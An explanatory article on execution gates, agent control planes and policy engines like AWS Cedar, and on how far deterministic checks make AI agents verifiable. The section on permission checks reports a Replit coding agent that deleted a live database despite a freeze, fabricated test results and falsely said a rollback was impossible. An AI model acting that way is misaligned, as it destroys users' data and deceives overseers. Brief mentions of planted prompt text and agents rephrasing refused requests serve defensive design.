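# Agentic control planes and neuro-symbolic AI: does separating the model from deterministic logic make systems verifiable?

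## What is separated, and what "verifiable" can mean

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools. The model itself only produces text. A tool call is a structured request in that text, such as "look up order A173" or "refund 80 dollars". The software around the model runs the matching function and adds the result to the model's next input. This is how an agent can send emails, change database records and move money.

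Language models can respond to the same request in different and sometimes unforeseen ways. One approach is to have the model propose what to do and a more predictable component decide what the system carries out or accepts. That component may be a formal logic or ordinary deterministic code, which gives the same output whenever its input and the stored state are the same. Software companies sell versions of this design for business agents, and mathematicians use one in which a small program checks every proof that a model writes. Advocates of the design call these systems verifiable, but the word covers several different claims, and a system can satisfy one of them while failing the rest.

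### Where the variation comes from

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a score z for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is a setting called the temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy customer-support agent with four possible continuations. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking a clarifying question 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. At T = 1, software that draws at random from the resulting distribution chooses them about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2% of the time, respectively. A temperature of 2 raises the chance of denial to 8%, and a temperature of 0.5 cuts it to 0.1%. A different token usually changes the wording in a chat, but in an agent it can change the tool call,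 after which the model receives a different result and the two runs diverge permanently.

Engineers can switch off the random draw by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the highest-scoring token. Outputs still vary, because computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in the last digits. The order of addition depends on how the hardware divides the work. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four open models without sampling on twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size (the number of requests that the hardware handles together). In a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve set-ups. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation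 was 1 point, so much of the 9 probably reflects how few questions the competition has. In one run that they print, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the answers diverged from that word on. Calculating in 32-bit numbers removed nearly all of the variation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports a matching pattern across several processors, with the noise mattering for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all near 0 or 1.

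When a model runs on a shared server, much of the variation in its output comes from other customers' load. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, whose engineers traced most of the variation to batch sizes that rise and fall with traffic. *The Unseen Variable*, a secondhand summary of that work, reports that 1,000 runs of one large model at temperature zero gave 80 different completions, and that all 1,000 agreed once the engineers had made the arithmetic independent of batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% from this kind of fix. LMSYS's software can also repeat a run exactly with sampling on, by fixing the seed for the pseudo-random numbers.

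None of this helps with wording. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" are different inputs, and a perfectly deterministic model may treat them differently every time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave 15 models the same tasks five times over, then again in five paraphrases, then again with deliberate faults in the tools. Most agents coped well with the broken tools, while many did worse when the same instruction came in other words. They also succeeded and failed inconsistently on identical tasks at temperature zero. (Reasoning models do not offer that setting and ran on their defaults, so some of their inconsistency may be ordinary sampling.)

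Errors can also build up over a run, because an agent that picks the wrong tool early or misreads a result carries the mistake into later steps (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026, *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*). *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) cites a benchmark with runs of up to fifteen user turns and more than 150 tool calls, on which agents completed at most half of the easy tasks and under a tenth of the hardest. Long tasks are also harder in themselves, so these figures cannot show how much of the failure comes from accumulated errors. Some differences between runs are harmless, since two runs may reach the same booking through different steps.

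### Repeatable does not mean correct

Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, and four give 0.36. Zero successes also give 1, because an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent. In their data, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Repeatability does not show whether an agent's behaviour is good. Suppose the toy support agent should have escalated the case. With sampling at T = 1, it escalates about one time in five. At temperature zero, it looks up the order every time and never escalates. Repeatability is still useful because it lets engineers replay an incident and test whether a software change altered the agent's behaviour.

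The deterministic part can sit outside the model. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes letting a coding agent's output vary freely inside a bounded working area. Before the run starts, engineers fix the conditions that a result must meet, such as passing tests or adding no new dependencies. A check at the exit then decides whether the result becomes the official version of the software. Two runs may produce different code and both pass, but the rule for admission must not vary. This only works if the agent can do nothing irreversible before the check, which is easy to arrange for draft code and hard for a payment.

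### Where the vocabulary comes from

"Control plane" is a term from computer networks. A router has a data plane, which forwards each packet by looking up its destination in a table, and a control plane, which computes that table. In the late 2000s, network engineers began to move the control plane out of individual routers and into central software. Cloud engineers then borrowed the term for the programs that start, configure and monitor a fleet of machines. In both settings, the control plane normally stays out of the path of individual packets, so a router whose control plane has crashed can often keep forwarding for a while with its last table.

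A different precedent, from computer security, is the reference monitor, which Anderson (1972) described for the US Air Force in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. A reference monitor checks a program's attempts to reach data or a device against a record of what that program may do. It must check every attempt, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to analyse and test in full. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called the first requirement complete mediation. For an agent, it means that no action can reach the outside world without passing the check. The size requirement applies to the trusted components, the parts that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. The guarantee gets weaker as the number of these components grows. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* distinguishes the monitor from the specification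 it enforces. This distinction matters because a monitor can work correctly and still enforce a bad specification.

Control engineers faced a related problem with aircraft and industrial plants, where a complex controller performs better than a simple one but is too hard to verify fully. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, the complex controller runs the system most of the time. A decision module monitors the system's state and switches to a simple, well-understood controller before the system leaves the region from which the simple controller can still recover. The design needs this safe fallback because an aircraft cannot just stop, so a veto alone would be useless. It also needs a model of the system accurate enough to determine where recovery is still possible. A safe fallback is easier to find for a support agent,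 since declining a refund and calling a human is usually safe.

Writers on agents now use "control plane" in two senses. Much of the software industry means a layer outside the agents that registers, permits, monitors and governs them across an organisation. Others mean a check that an action must pass before it is executed. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, call their design a deterministic control plane, and it is a reference monitor in the traditional sense. The model proposes an action from a finite list, a checker that contains no language model allows or denies it, and a trusted adapter makes the call if it is allowed. Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, make a broader separation between a probabilistic execution plane, which covers what the system can compute, and a deterministic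 control plane, which covers what it should compute. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) combines both senses in one system. It has a registry of approved agents and skills, and code checks each tool use against lists of forbidden commands and file paths before it runs.

A network engineer would find the second sense odd, because code that every action must pass through belongs to the data plane, as a firewall does. The confusion matters in practice because a registry can list every agent in a company and log everything they do without being able to stop a single refund. It is clearer to keep "agent control plane" for the management layer and to call the code that allows or refuses each tool call before it runs an "execution gate".

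### Neuro-symbolic AI

A neuro-symbolic system combines a neural network with explicit rules, logic, search or proof. In his 2020 lecture *The Third AI Summer*, the computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted these combinations into six types, with a notation that shows which part contains which.

| Kautz's notation | How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic Neuro Symbolic | Words or other symbols go in and come out, and everything between is neural | A language model that translates a sentence |
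| Symbolic[Neuro] | A symbolic program is in charge and calls a network as a subroutine | AlphaGo, whose tree search calls networks to assess Go positions |
| Neuro \| Symbolic | A network turns raw input into symbols for a separate reasoning program | The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which answers questions about pictures |
| Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro | Symbolic rules produce the examples on which a network trains | A network that learned integration from machine-generated pairs of functions and integrals |
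| Neuro with Symbolic as subscript | Logical rules shape the structure of the network | Logic Tensor Networks |
| Neuro[Symbolic] | A network calls a symbolic reasoner in the course of its own work | A chatbot that calls an algebra program |

Kautz described the last type as an aim for the field; the chatbot is a later example, and a modest one.

An agent behind an execution gate fits two rows of the table. The model is a network that calls programs, which is Neuro[Symbolic]. The gate is a program that accepts or rejects what a network proposes, which is close to Symbolic[Neuro]. Only the second arrangement gives a reason to expect the rules to hold, because a model that can call an algebra program can also fail to call it or fail to use its answer.

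Chiatti and colleagues define neuro-symbolic AI broadly. The symbolic part can be any computer program, so the definition covers both AlphaProof, in which a network searches for proofs that a proof checker then certifies, and an ordinary tool-calling agent, even one with no check on its calls. We can therefore infer little about verification from the label. Chiatti and colleagues rate the assurances a system offers on a separate scale, from networks that need testing from outside to networks whose structure rules out a violation.

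### What a monitor can enforce

Computer scientists divide the properties of a running program into two basic kinds. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and any violation happens at a definite step. Once an agent has refunded the same order twice, nothing it does later can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every customer with a valid claim getting an answer. No finite part of a run can violate it, because the answer may still come.

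Fred Schneider of Cornell University showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that watches one run as it unfolds, and can only stop it, can enforce only safety properties. The monitor decides from the run's past alone, so if it stops a run at some step, it must also stop every other run with the same beginning. The rule must therefore be one where nothing later in the run can undo a violation. The monitor must also act after finitely many steps, so any violation must be detectable by then. These two conditions define a safety property. Such a monitor cannot make an agent answer a customer, because stopping the agent does not produce an answer. It also cannot enforce a rule that compares runs, such as "two customers with the same claim get the same treatment whatever their names", because it sees only one run.

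The result does not imply that a monitor can enforce every safety property. For example, "every claim gets an answer within two days" is a safety property because a breach can be detected at the end of the second day. But a monitor cannot prevent that breach by stopping the agent, because the deadline will still pass.

*From Craft to Kernel (2026)* raises a different objection to gates, which is that rules at the boundary leave the model's internal planning unverified, and brittle planning can still produce an unsafe sequence of actions. The objection is fair about the agent's reasoning, but it applies to sequences only if the gate has no memory. A monitor in Schneider's sense can keep a record of everything the agent has done so far, and a rule such as "no second refund on one order" requires such a record. The harder problem is that somebody has to anticipate the dangerous sequence and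 write a rule against it.

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker showed in 2005 that a monitor that can also suppress and insert actions can enforce some properties beyond safety. Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Control Layer*, built a gate of roughly this sort for price offers, refunds and payments. It can approve an action, revise it, block it or pass it to a human. Across several models, unsafe executions fell from 88% to 0%, and valid successes rose from 12% to 96%. Testing parts of the gate separately showed that blocking alone did not produce the gain; the agents also needed a structured way to recover from a refusal. The 0% describes only what happened in their tests. The 88% baseline also suggests that the unsafe action was the natural one in these scenarios, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to everyday work.

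### Four claims about one refund

Suppose a shop lets an agent refund orders. Its written policy allows refunds for faulty items within 30 days of delivery. The gate holds a specification, which is a rule written in a formal language so that a machine can check behaviour against it. The specification permits a refund if the amount does not exceed the price, delivery was at most 30 days ago, and the order has not been refunded before. A customer writes that her $80 lamp, delivered twelve days ago, is broken.

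A **repeatable decision** means that the gate gives the same verdict whenever the request and state are the same. It allows an 80-dollar refund on day 12 however often engineers replay the request. It refuses the refund on day 31, but its decisions are still repeatable because the state has changed. This claim covers only the gate, so the agent may look up the order first on one run and ask for a photograph on another. Engineers can establish repeatability by reading the gate's code and replaying the logs. They can no longer claim it if the gate uses an ordinary hosted language model to judge whether the lamp sounds broken.

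**Rule conformance** means that every action the system executes satisfies the specification. Bhattarai and Vu state this as a theorem. If the checking function is deterministic, contains no language model and mediates every action, then no model output can cause an action that the function denies. The proof is short because the premises already contain most of the conclusion. The last premise fails if the agent also has a tool for issuing store credit or can write to the payments database, since 500 dollars can then leave the shop without the function checking the request. The function also depends on its data, and a wrong delivery date in the order system can let through a refund that the policy forbids. Bhattarai and Vu limit their guarantee to authorisation and exclude harm through permitted actions, such as a harmful email sent by someone with permission to send email.

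**Task correctness** means that the user's task ends in the right result. Suppose a customer has bought two lamps in separate orders and the agent refunds the wrong one. The gate lets the refund through because both orders are recent and the amount fits. In the simulated airline service desk that Rabanser and colleagues used, wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation across all models, as judged by a language model. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) describes the same limit in pharmaceutical quality control. Software can confirm that an agent classified a contamination incident as "minor", "major" or "critical", but not that the classification was right. The paper describes a trade-off in which simple checks on the form of an answer are easy to verify but catch little, while the conditions people care about,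 such as whether a remedy addresses the cause of a fault, are beyond formal methods alone. For most office tasks, the evidence of correctness has to be statistical, from many trials with known answers.

A gate that refuses every request would satisfy both repeatable decision and rule conformance, but it would also block valid refunds. A fairer measure is the safe success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly and without breaking a rule.

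A specification is **faithful** if the formal rule matches what its writers meant. The shop's policy refers to faulty items, but the formal rule doesn't mention faults. The agent could therefore refund every working lamp delivered this month, and an auditor who compared the log with the specification would find nothing wrong. The shop could add a condition that the item be faulty, but if the agent fills in that field, the model is again making the decision. Rombach and colleagues find the same problem on a larger scale in drug and medical-device regulation, where the texts leave preconditions unstated and several sets of rules apply at once. Language models can draft the formal version (autoformalization), but the draft then becomes one of the trusted components unless somebody checks it. A machine can test the draft for contradictions, but the policy's writers have to judge whether it matches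 their intent, which they can do by reading it and trying it on cases.

### The arithmetic of imperfect gates

Many gates are themselves statistical, for instance when a second language model reviews the actions of the first. They miss some of what they should stop, and over a long run the misses add up. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 2% chance of proposing a forbidden action, about the weight that the toy support agent gave to denying the request. Suppose also that the steps are independent, which real steps are not. Over 50 steps without a gate, the chance of at least one violation is

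1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

Now add a gate that catches 94% of forbidden proposals, again independently. A violation gets through at any given step with probability 0.02 × 0.06 = 0.0012, and over the whole run the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.0012)^50 ≈ 0.06

That is a tenfold improvement, but about 5.8% of runs still contain a violation, and that share rises to 45% for tasks of 500 steps.

Dropping the assumption of independence would not raise the risk above 6%, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances, here 50 × 0.0012. The 94% is less reliable, because testers measure such a rate on a particular set of proposals. It may not hold for an agent that rephrases a refused request until a version passes, or for an attacker who searches for the remaining 6%.

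If a gate never wrongly allows an action and mediation is complete, the 0.06 in the product becomes zero. The result is then zero for any number of steps and any model error rate, including one that an attacker can provoke. This is why advocates of deterministic checks find them attractive and regard them as more than better filters. But the zero covers only violations of the rule, and in the shop, refunding a working lamp did not violate it.

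## Products sold as agent control planes

Since the autumn of 2025, software companies have sold the management layer for agents as a separate product. A large firm may run hundreds of agents, built by different teams with different vendors' tools, and its managers often cannot say which agents exist or what they are allowed to do. Vendors promise to provide that information, and many also promise control. These promises can be judged by what each function does to an agent's action. Some functions only list the agent, others record the action for later review, and a few prevent it.

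### How the term became a market category

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, opened a preview of its "agent control plane" in October 2025. GitHub's *Enterprise AI controls & the agent control plane are in public preview* describes functions of all three kinds. Administrators get a list of every agent session in the last 24 hours. New fields in the audit log record whether an agent carried out an action and on whose behalf. One preventive function blocks edits to the files that define a company's approved agents. Another restricts which tool servers an agent may connect to through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. Neither of these two functions checks what an agent does with a tool once connected.

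A month later, Microsoft (2025) introduced Agent 365 as "the control plane for AI agents", with a registry, access control, visualization, interoperability and security. It became generally available in May 2026. By mid-November, according to Microsoft (2026), organisations had registered more than 50 million agents, though these need not be in active use. For its dashboard totals, Microsoft defines an agent as an AI-powered entity that performs "tasks or interactions" at least semi-autonomously, so the 50 million may include many simple question-answering assistants. The product page was still titled "The Control Plane for Agents" in October, but in its November announcement Microsoft calls Agent 365 "the observability platform for AI", which suits a product that mostly lists and records.

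The market research firm Forrester made "agent control plane" a product category. In December 2025, its *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market* divided business software for agents into three planes. The build plane contains the tools for making agents. The orchestration plane fits agents into business processes and routes tasks. The control plane supervises all the agents, whoever built them and wherever they run. Forrester also announced that it would evaluate vendors of control plane software.

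The resulting report, *The Agentic Control Plane Solutions Landscape*, came out on 24 June 2026 and covers 33 vendors. Airia (2026), one of those vendors, quotes its advice that "Buyers can't govern agents they can't see", which puts discovery and inventory first. Another, WSO2, says that the companies entered the market from different areas, including cloud hosting, monitoring software and agent-building frameworks. A Forrester Landscape describes a market, while a separate report, the Wave, compares the leading products. Forrester's *Launching The Agentic Development Platforms Vendor Landscape, Q3 2026* (2026) promises a Wave for a neighbouring market, but none seems to have appeared so far for agent control planes. Inclusion in the Landscape therefore means that Forrester counts a product in the category, but gives little indication of how well it works.

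### Where the definitions disagree

Forrester first defined the agent control plane as a layer that "inventories, governs, orchestrates, and assures" agents across vendors, even though it had just given orchestration a separate plane. The 2026 definition that Airia quotes omits "orchestrates" and describes a layer that applies "a consistent envelope of oversight, governance, and controls" to every agent.

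IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* defines the layer much more broadly, so that it also deploys and operates the agents, routes requests to them, retries failed tool calls and manages their memory. When a customer complains about a bill, IBM's control plane picks the billing agent, restricts the account data that agent can reach and logs the exchange. Forrester would leave the choice of agent to the orchestration plane. Snowflake's *The Agentic Control Plane* defines the layer in almost the same words as IBM, but adds the supply of "governed context", such as the company's current definition of a promising sales lead.

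These differences reflect what each company already sells. IBM's product in this market is watsonx Orchestrate, which coordinates agents, while Snowflake stores and analyses company data. Fiddler, a monitoring company also on Forrester's list, complains that many firms have applied the term to existing products and that it is starting to lose its meaning.

A control plane that fits the broad definitions is harder to verify. A reference monitor should be small enough for people to analyse in full, but a program that chooses agents, stores their memories, retries their calls and also enforces the rules will be large. IBM advises keeping routing and policy enforcement in separate modules so that each can change independently. This separation would also leave a smaller piece of code to verify.

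Analysts disagree on whether Microsoft sells an agent control plane. Current Analysis' *Lack of AI Agent Oversight Brings Dueling Approaches* (2026) describes Microsoft's architecture as distributed across its own platforms rather than a separate layer above every vendor's agents. Verdict's *Controversy arises over differing approaches to agentic orchestration* makes the same distinction, placing Oracle with Microsoft in the distributed group and IBM, Salesforce and ServiceNow in the other. Verdict's account of Microsoft concerns Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents. Microsoft's Agent 365, which also covers agents from Amazon and Google, fits Forrester's definition better.

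### The case for governing from outside

Forrester argues that governance must sit outside both the build and the orchestration environments. Companies will use agents from many vendors, and each vendor's controls stop at the edge of its own platform. An agent or the software running it may also behave unpredictably, and controls that live inside the same software may then fail along with it. Forrester points to precedents in other fields. At Airbnb, guardrails independent of the service under test halt an experiment when its measurements drift too far. At JPMorgan, a separate group validates the models that product teams build. Fiddler adds a conflict of interest, since a vendor cannot judge its own agents impartially. (Fiddler sells the independent alternative.)

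The argument holds for tampering, because an agent has a harder time disabling a control it cannot reach. But separation does not provide complete mediation, in which every action is checked before it takes effect. Forrester calls the arrangement "out-of-band", a network management term for reaching equipment through a channel that carries no ordinary traffic. Software in that position can change a policy, but it can block a refund only if some component in the refund's path applies the policy before the money moves. The Airbnb guardrails, for example, act only after the measurements have moved, when some customers have already seen the bad version, which is tolerable for a website experiment but much less so for payments.

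The consulting firm BCG also wants the control layer separate from the tools for building agents, but it warns that a layer apart from teams' daily work becomes "shelfware". It recommends templates with identity, registration and monitoring built in, so that the compliant way to build an agent is also the quickest. This is compatible with Forrester's view, because software can be technically independent of an agent and still be part of how people work. BCG expects some teams to ignore the templates, so it also wants a check that stops unregistered agents when they call a company system. That check, too, has to be in the path of the call.

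A control plane for every vendor's agents also needs common standards, and in the spring of 2026 Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026) found three kinds missing:

- **Records of activity.** OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, has conventions for logging model calls and tool use, but they were still experimental. They cover what an agent executed and leave out which business policy applied to it.
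- **Identity.** No mature standard lets an agent's permissions, tools and spending limits travel with it from one platform to another. Forrester considers this the most serious gap.
- **Instructions between planes.** If an administrator withdraws an agent's access to a tool, the orchestration software has to turn that decision into a limit on running workflows. No common format for such an instruction exists.

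Engineers therefore write the connections by hand for each integration, and Forrester concludes that this ties control planes to particular platforms for now. Each connection also becomes one of the trusted components, because revoking a permission has no effect if the connection fails to deliver the message. The US standards agency NIST began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. In December, John Cannava, chief information officer of the identity-software company Ping, still said in IT Brew's *AI agents learned to talk big in 2026* (2026) that the market had not defined a reference architecture.

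### One agent in Agent 365

Microsoft's public documentation is detailed enough to follow an agent through Agent 365 step by step. Suppose the shop from the refund example built its agent on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models and agents, and manages it with Agent 365.

| Step | What happens to the refund agent | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | It appears in a central registry | Lists |
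| Identity | It gets an account separate from any employee's | Lists, and makes the later steps possible |
| Permissions | The identity service refuses it access to some resources | Prevents |
| Logging | The system stores its requests, tool calls and results | Records |
| Alert | Administrators see a sign of risk | Records |
| Suspension | An administrator blocks it or withdraws its access | Prevents later actions |

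To register the agent, an administrator links the two platforms by choosing Amazon and a region, entering credentials, saving the connection and starting a sync, according to Microsoft's instructions. According to Microsoft, the agent's registry entry then shows details such as its owner, its permissions and the data and tools it can reach. In the preview version of the instructions, Microsoft promised scheduled syncs for a later release, so an agent created between syncs could be missing from the registry. Registration does not restrain the agent. When Microsoft introduced a new interface for registering agents, it told customers in *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* that the change did not affect agents' behaviour or their access to customer data.

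Microsoft gives agents on Bedrock an account in Entra, its service for managing sign-ins and permissions. In November 2026, it began extending these accounts to agents on other companies' platforms, including Google, Salesforce and OpenAI. The extension is in preview, and its capabilities vary by platform. An agent with its own account can appear in logs under its own name, and administrators can withdraw its access without changing an employee's access.

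Entra can then refuse the agent access to a resource, either because the agent lacks permission or because a policy blocks it based on how risky it currently looks. This is coarse prevention. It can keep the refund agent out of the payroll system, but once the agent is allowed to use the payments system, other code has to apply the 30-day rule. Entra also checks only the requests that reach it, so an agent with a stored password for an outside payment service could go around it. Microsoft's overview says that Defender, the company's security software, can also block unsafe behaviour in real time. Microsoft presents this as threat detection, which can miss things, so the arithmetic of imperfect gates applies.

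On supported platforms, the log records people's requests, the agent's actions, the models and tools it called, and whether it succeeded. The same information feeds dashboards, alerts and a continuously updated estimate of each agent's risk. An alert about an improper refund arrives after the agent has tried to make it, so the refund will already have been paid unless something else blocked it.

Suspending an agent can mean several different operations, and some stop it in more places than others. Microsoft says that blocking an agent in the admin centre prevents anyone in the organisation from using it. An older Microsoft notice, *Manage SharePoint agents in Copilot Control System*, said that blocking an agent built on a company's SharePoint documents affected only Copilot Chat and left the agent available in SharePoint and Teams. Microsoft may have changed this since. Rencore's *Automation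 actions for Microsoft Agent 365* describes a policy that stops unapproved agents from running on employees' Windows computers if the company manages them.

The shop's agent is harder to stop because it runs at Amazon. In May 2026, Agent 365 could discover and list such agents, but the commands to start, stop and delete them were to come "soon", according to WWT's *Microsoft Agent 365, now generally available, expands capabilities and integrations*, a partner's copy of Microsoft's announcement. An administrator can still withdraw access through the agent's Entra account. That would cut the agent off from everything that relies on Entra, but the agent could keep running at Amazon with any other credentials it holds.

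### What a list or a log can support

An inventory of agents does not by itself support any of the four claims. Rule conformance across a company still requires one, because an agent that nobody knows about may be running without a gate. A registry also does not show what is missing from it. Airia reports Forrester's finding that organisations significantly underestimate how much AI they use.

An audit log supports more, provided it records every refund with the price, the delivery date and any earlier refund on the same order. An auditor can then run the shop's specification over the log and find each violation. If there are none, rule conformance held for the period the log covers. This result doesn't cover later refunds, and it depends on the log being complete and having the right fields. GitHub's new fields identify the agent and the person behind it, which settles who is responsible,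 but an auditor checking the 30-day rule would also need the delivery date the system had at the time.

A log can also help show that decisions are repeatable if it records every input to each decision. Risk-based access makes this harder because the agent's risk estimate changes constantly, so an identical request may pass in the morning and fail in the afternoon. Such a decision is repeatable only if the estimate is part of the state and engineers can recover its value at the time of the decision.

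The log alone cannot establish that a task was done correctly, because a refund for the wrong lamp can go through without a technical error and appear as a success. Auditors can compare a sample of refunds with what the customers asked for, but they have to judge for themselves whether each refund was correct. Reading the log this way might also reveal an unfaithful specification, for instance if a manager notices refunds for lamps that worked.

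### Newer products and the evidence of effect

Several products launched since the Forrester report check an agent's requests before passing them on, although not all are called control planes. In *Akuity launches control plane for AI software delivery*, Lagonsin (2026) reports on one for agents that help release software. According to Akuity's *The Agentic Control Plane for Enterprise Software Delivery* (2026), every request passes through the company's layer, which applies the permissions of the person who connected the agent. An agent with its own direct access to the servers would bypass that check.

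The software company Apollo GraphQL previewed a finer control in October 2026. DeLisse, in *Introducing GraphOS Agent Services*, writes that agents are probabilistic and that controls on them "can't afford to be". He adds that a rule barring support staff from seeing credit scores works only if the software can identify which value in a response is a credit score. Most systems do not label their data that precisely, so they can only allow or block the whole call. Apollo's product relies on a description of the business and its data, which someone has to write and keep correct.

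Spectro Cloud's Agent Launchpad, an early preview from December 2026, gives each agent run its own small virtual machine and keeps the passwords and the service that makes decisions outside it (Help Net Security, *Spectro Cloud previews PaletteAI Agent Launchpad for air-gapped AI deployments*, 2026). An additional Nvidia processor is meant to stop the agent even if it escapes from that machine. These are vendors' claims about a new product, but keeping credentials away from the agent addresses the right problem. An agent that never holds the key to the payments system has to go through the component that holds it, which brings the design closer to complete mediation than any registry could.

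How much difference control planes make in practice is unclear, because the published figures mostly describe demand. In February 2026, Forrester polled 47 technology vendors, not their customers. It found that 79% considered agent control planes a distinct product category and 40% had customers asking to buy one. IBM cites a survey by its own institute in which 94% of enterprises said the uncontrolled spread of AI was raising security risk and complexity. This suggests a need for a remedy but isn't evidence that control planes work. BCG claims that its templates let teams ship compliant agents about ten times faster, based on set-up time falling from weeks to a day, but it publishes no measurements. Its account of a pharmaceutical company that adopted a control plane describes the plan and the organisational difficulties but gives no incident counts from before and after.

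None of these figures comes from an independent test, and none compares what agents do with and without a control plane. Researchers could run such a comparison by giving agents a mix of permitted and forbidden tasks and counting how many forbidden actions go through and how many permitted tasks still finish, as Shi and colleagues did for their gate on refunds and payments.

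## Permission checks on every tool call

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted his project's live database, despite a freeze he had put in place. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent had received repeated instructions to change nothing. It also fabricated test results and wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back, as Vanlightly recounts in a blog post.

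The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covers database changes. The company's chief executive apologised, and Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* lists the fixes as separating databases and making rollback safer.

The freeze was an instruction to the model, and the agent could still delete the database. No other software checked the deletion against the freeze before it ran. Separate databases do restrict the agent, because an agent whose password opens only a development copy cannot delete the live one, whatever text the model produces. But a password cannot express rules such as "refunds up to $500" or "no changes until Monday", which need an execution gate.

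### An $800 refund at Amazon's gate

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells such a gate as part of AgentCore, its set of services for running agents. The gate became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It works inside the AgentCore Gateway, a server that forwards agents' tool calls to the tools.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues for putting permission checks in the software that executes a model's proposed tool calls, because the model can act on the outside world only through that software. AWS treats the model as untrusted. Instructions in its prompt can fail when an attacker plants text in something the model reads. Checks inside each tool are more robust but hard to audit when scattered over many tools, and people who must approve every action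 get tired and stop looking.

Suppose a shop caps refunds at $500, and an agent working for a support employee proposes one of $800. The request goes through these steps:

1. The model writes a tool call with the name of the refund tool and the amount, 800.
2. The Gateway receives the call together with a signed token from the employee's sign-in. It turns the token into a *principal*, the party making the request, and attaches facts from the token, such as the employee's role, as tags.
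3. The Gateway fills in the rest of the request. The *action* is the refund tool, the *resource* is the Gateway itself, and the *context* holds the arguments that the model supplied.
4. The policy engine tests the request against every rule and returns a verdict.

The rules are in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for permissions. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* has a rule for almost exactly this case. With a role in place of a named employee, and a short name for the gateway, it becomes:

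```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "support" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

The employee has the right role, but the rule does not match because 800 is not less than 500. No other rule permits the refund, so the engine denies it and the refund tool does not run.

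Cedar has two kinds of rule, `permit` and `forbid`, and combines them in one way:

allow ⇔ (at least one permit matches) and (no forbid matches)

An empty set of rules therefore denies everything, which is what AWS means by default denial. If the shop forgets to write a rule allowing a refund, the customer is refused and may be annoyed, but the shop loses no money. Adding a `forbid` rule never allows anything new, and the order of the rules doesn't matter. The Gateway also omits a tool from the list it shows the agent if the current rules would deny every use of it.

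The AWS page also contains an example of a specification that doesn't match its requirement. The requirement allows refunds of "$500 or less", but the specification uses `< 500`, so the engine would always refuse a refund of exactly $500.

### What Amazon can prove about the rules

Cedar has no loops, and its rules cannot read or change stored data. Evaluation therefore always ends, and the same request always gets the same verdict. But a rule can read the clock, so engineers who replay a decision may need to know when it was made. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* says application developers typically report decision times of under a millisecond.

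To check that the engine follows the formula above, Cedar's developers also wrote a compact model of the engine in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They proved properties of the model, for instance that any request that matches a `forbid` rule is denied. Live requests go through separate, faster code written in Rust. The developers run both programs on large numbers of random rules and requests and investigate every difference. This is strong evidence that the Rust code matches the model, but not proof, since random tests can miss a rare input. The Lean model also leaves out the Gateway software that reads the token and assembles the request, so that software remains among the trusted components.

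Cedar Analysis provides a different kind of proof, about a customer's own rules. It translates the rules into logical formulas and uses a solver to check every possible request at once. It can prove that a rule never allows anything, such as one that requires a customer's tier to equal both Gold and Platinum. It can also prove that a rule always allows an action, or that a `forbid` completely cancels out a `permit`. AWS also verified the translator in Lean, according to a reference in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026).

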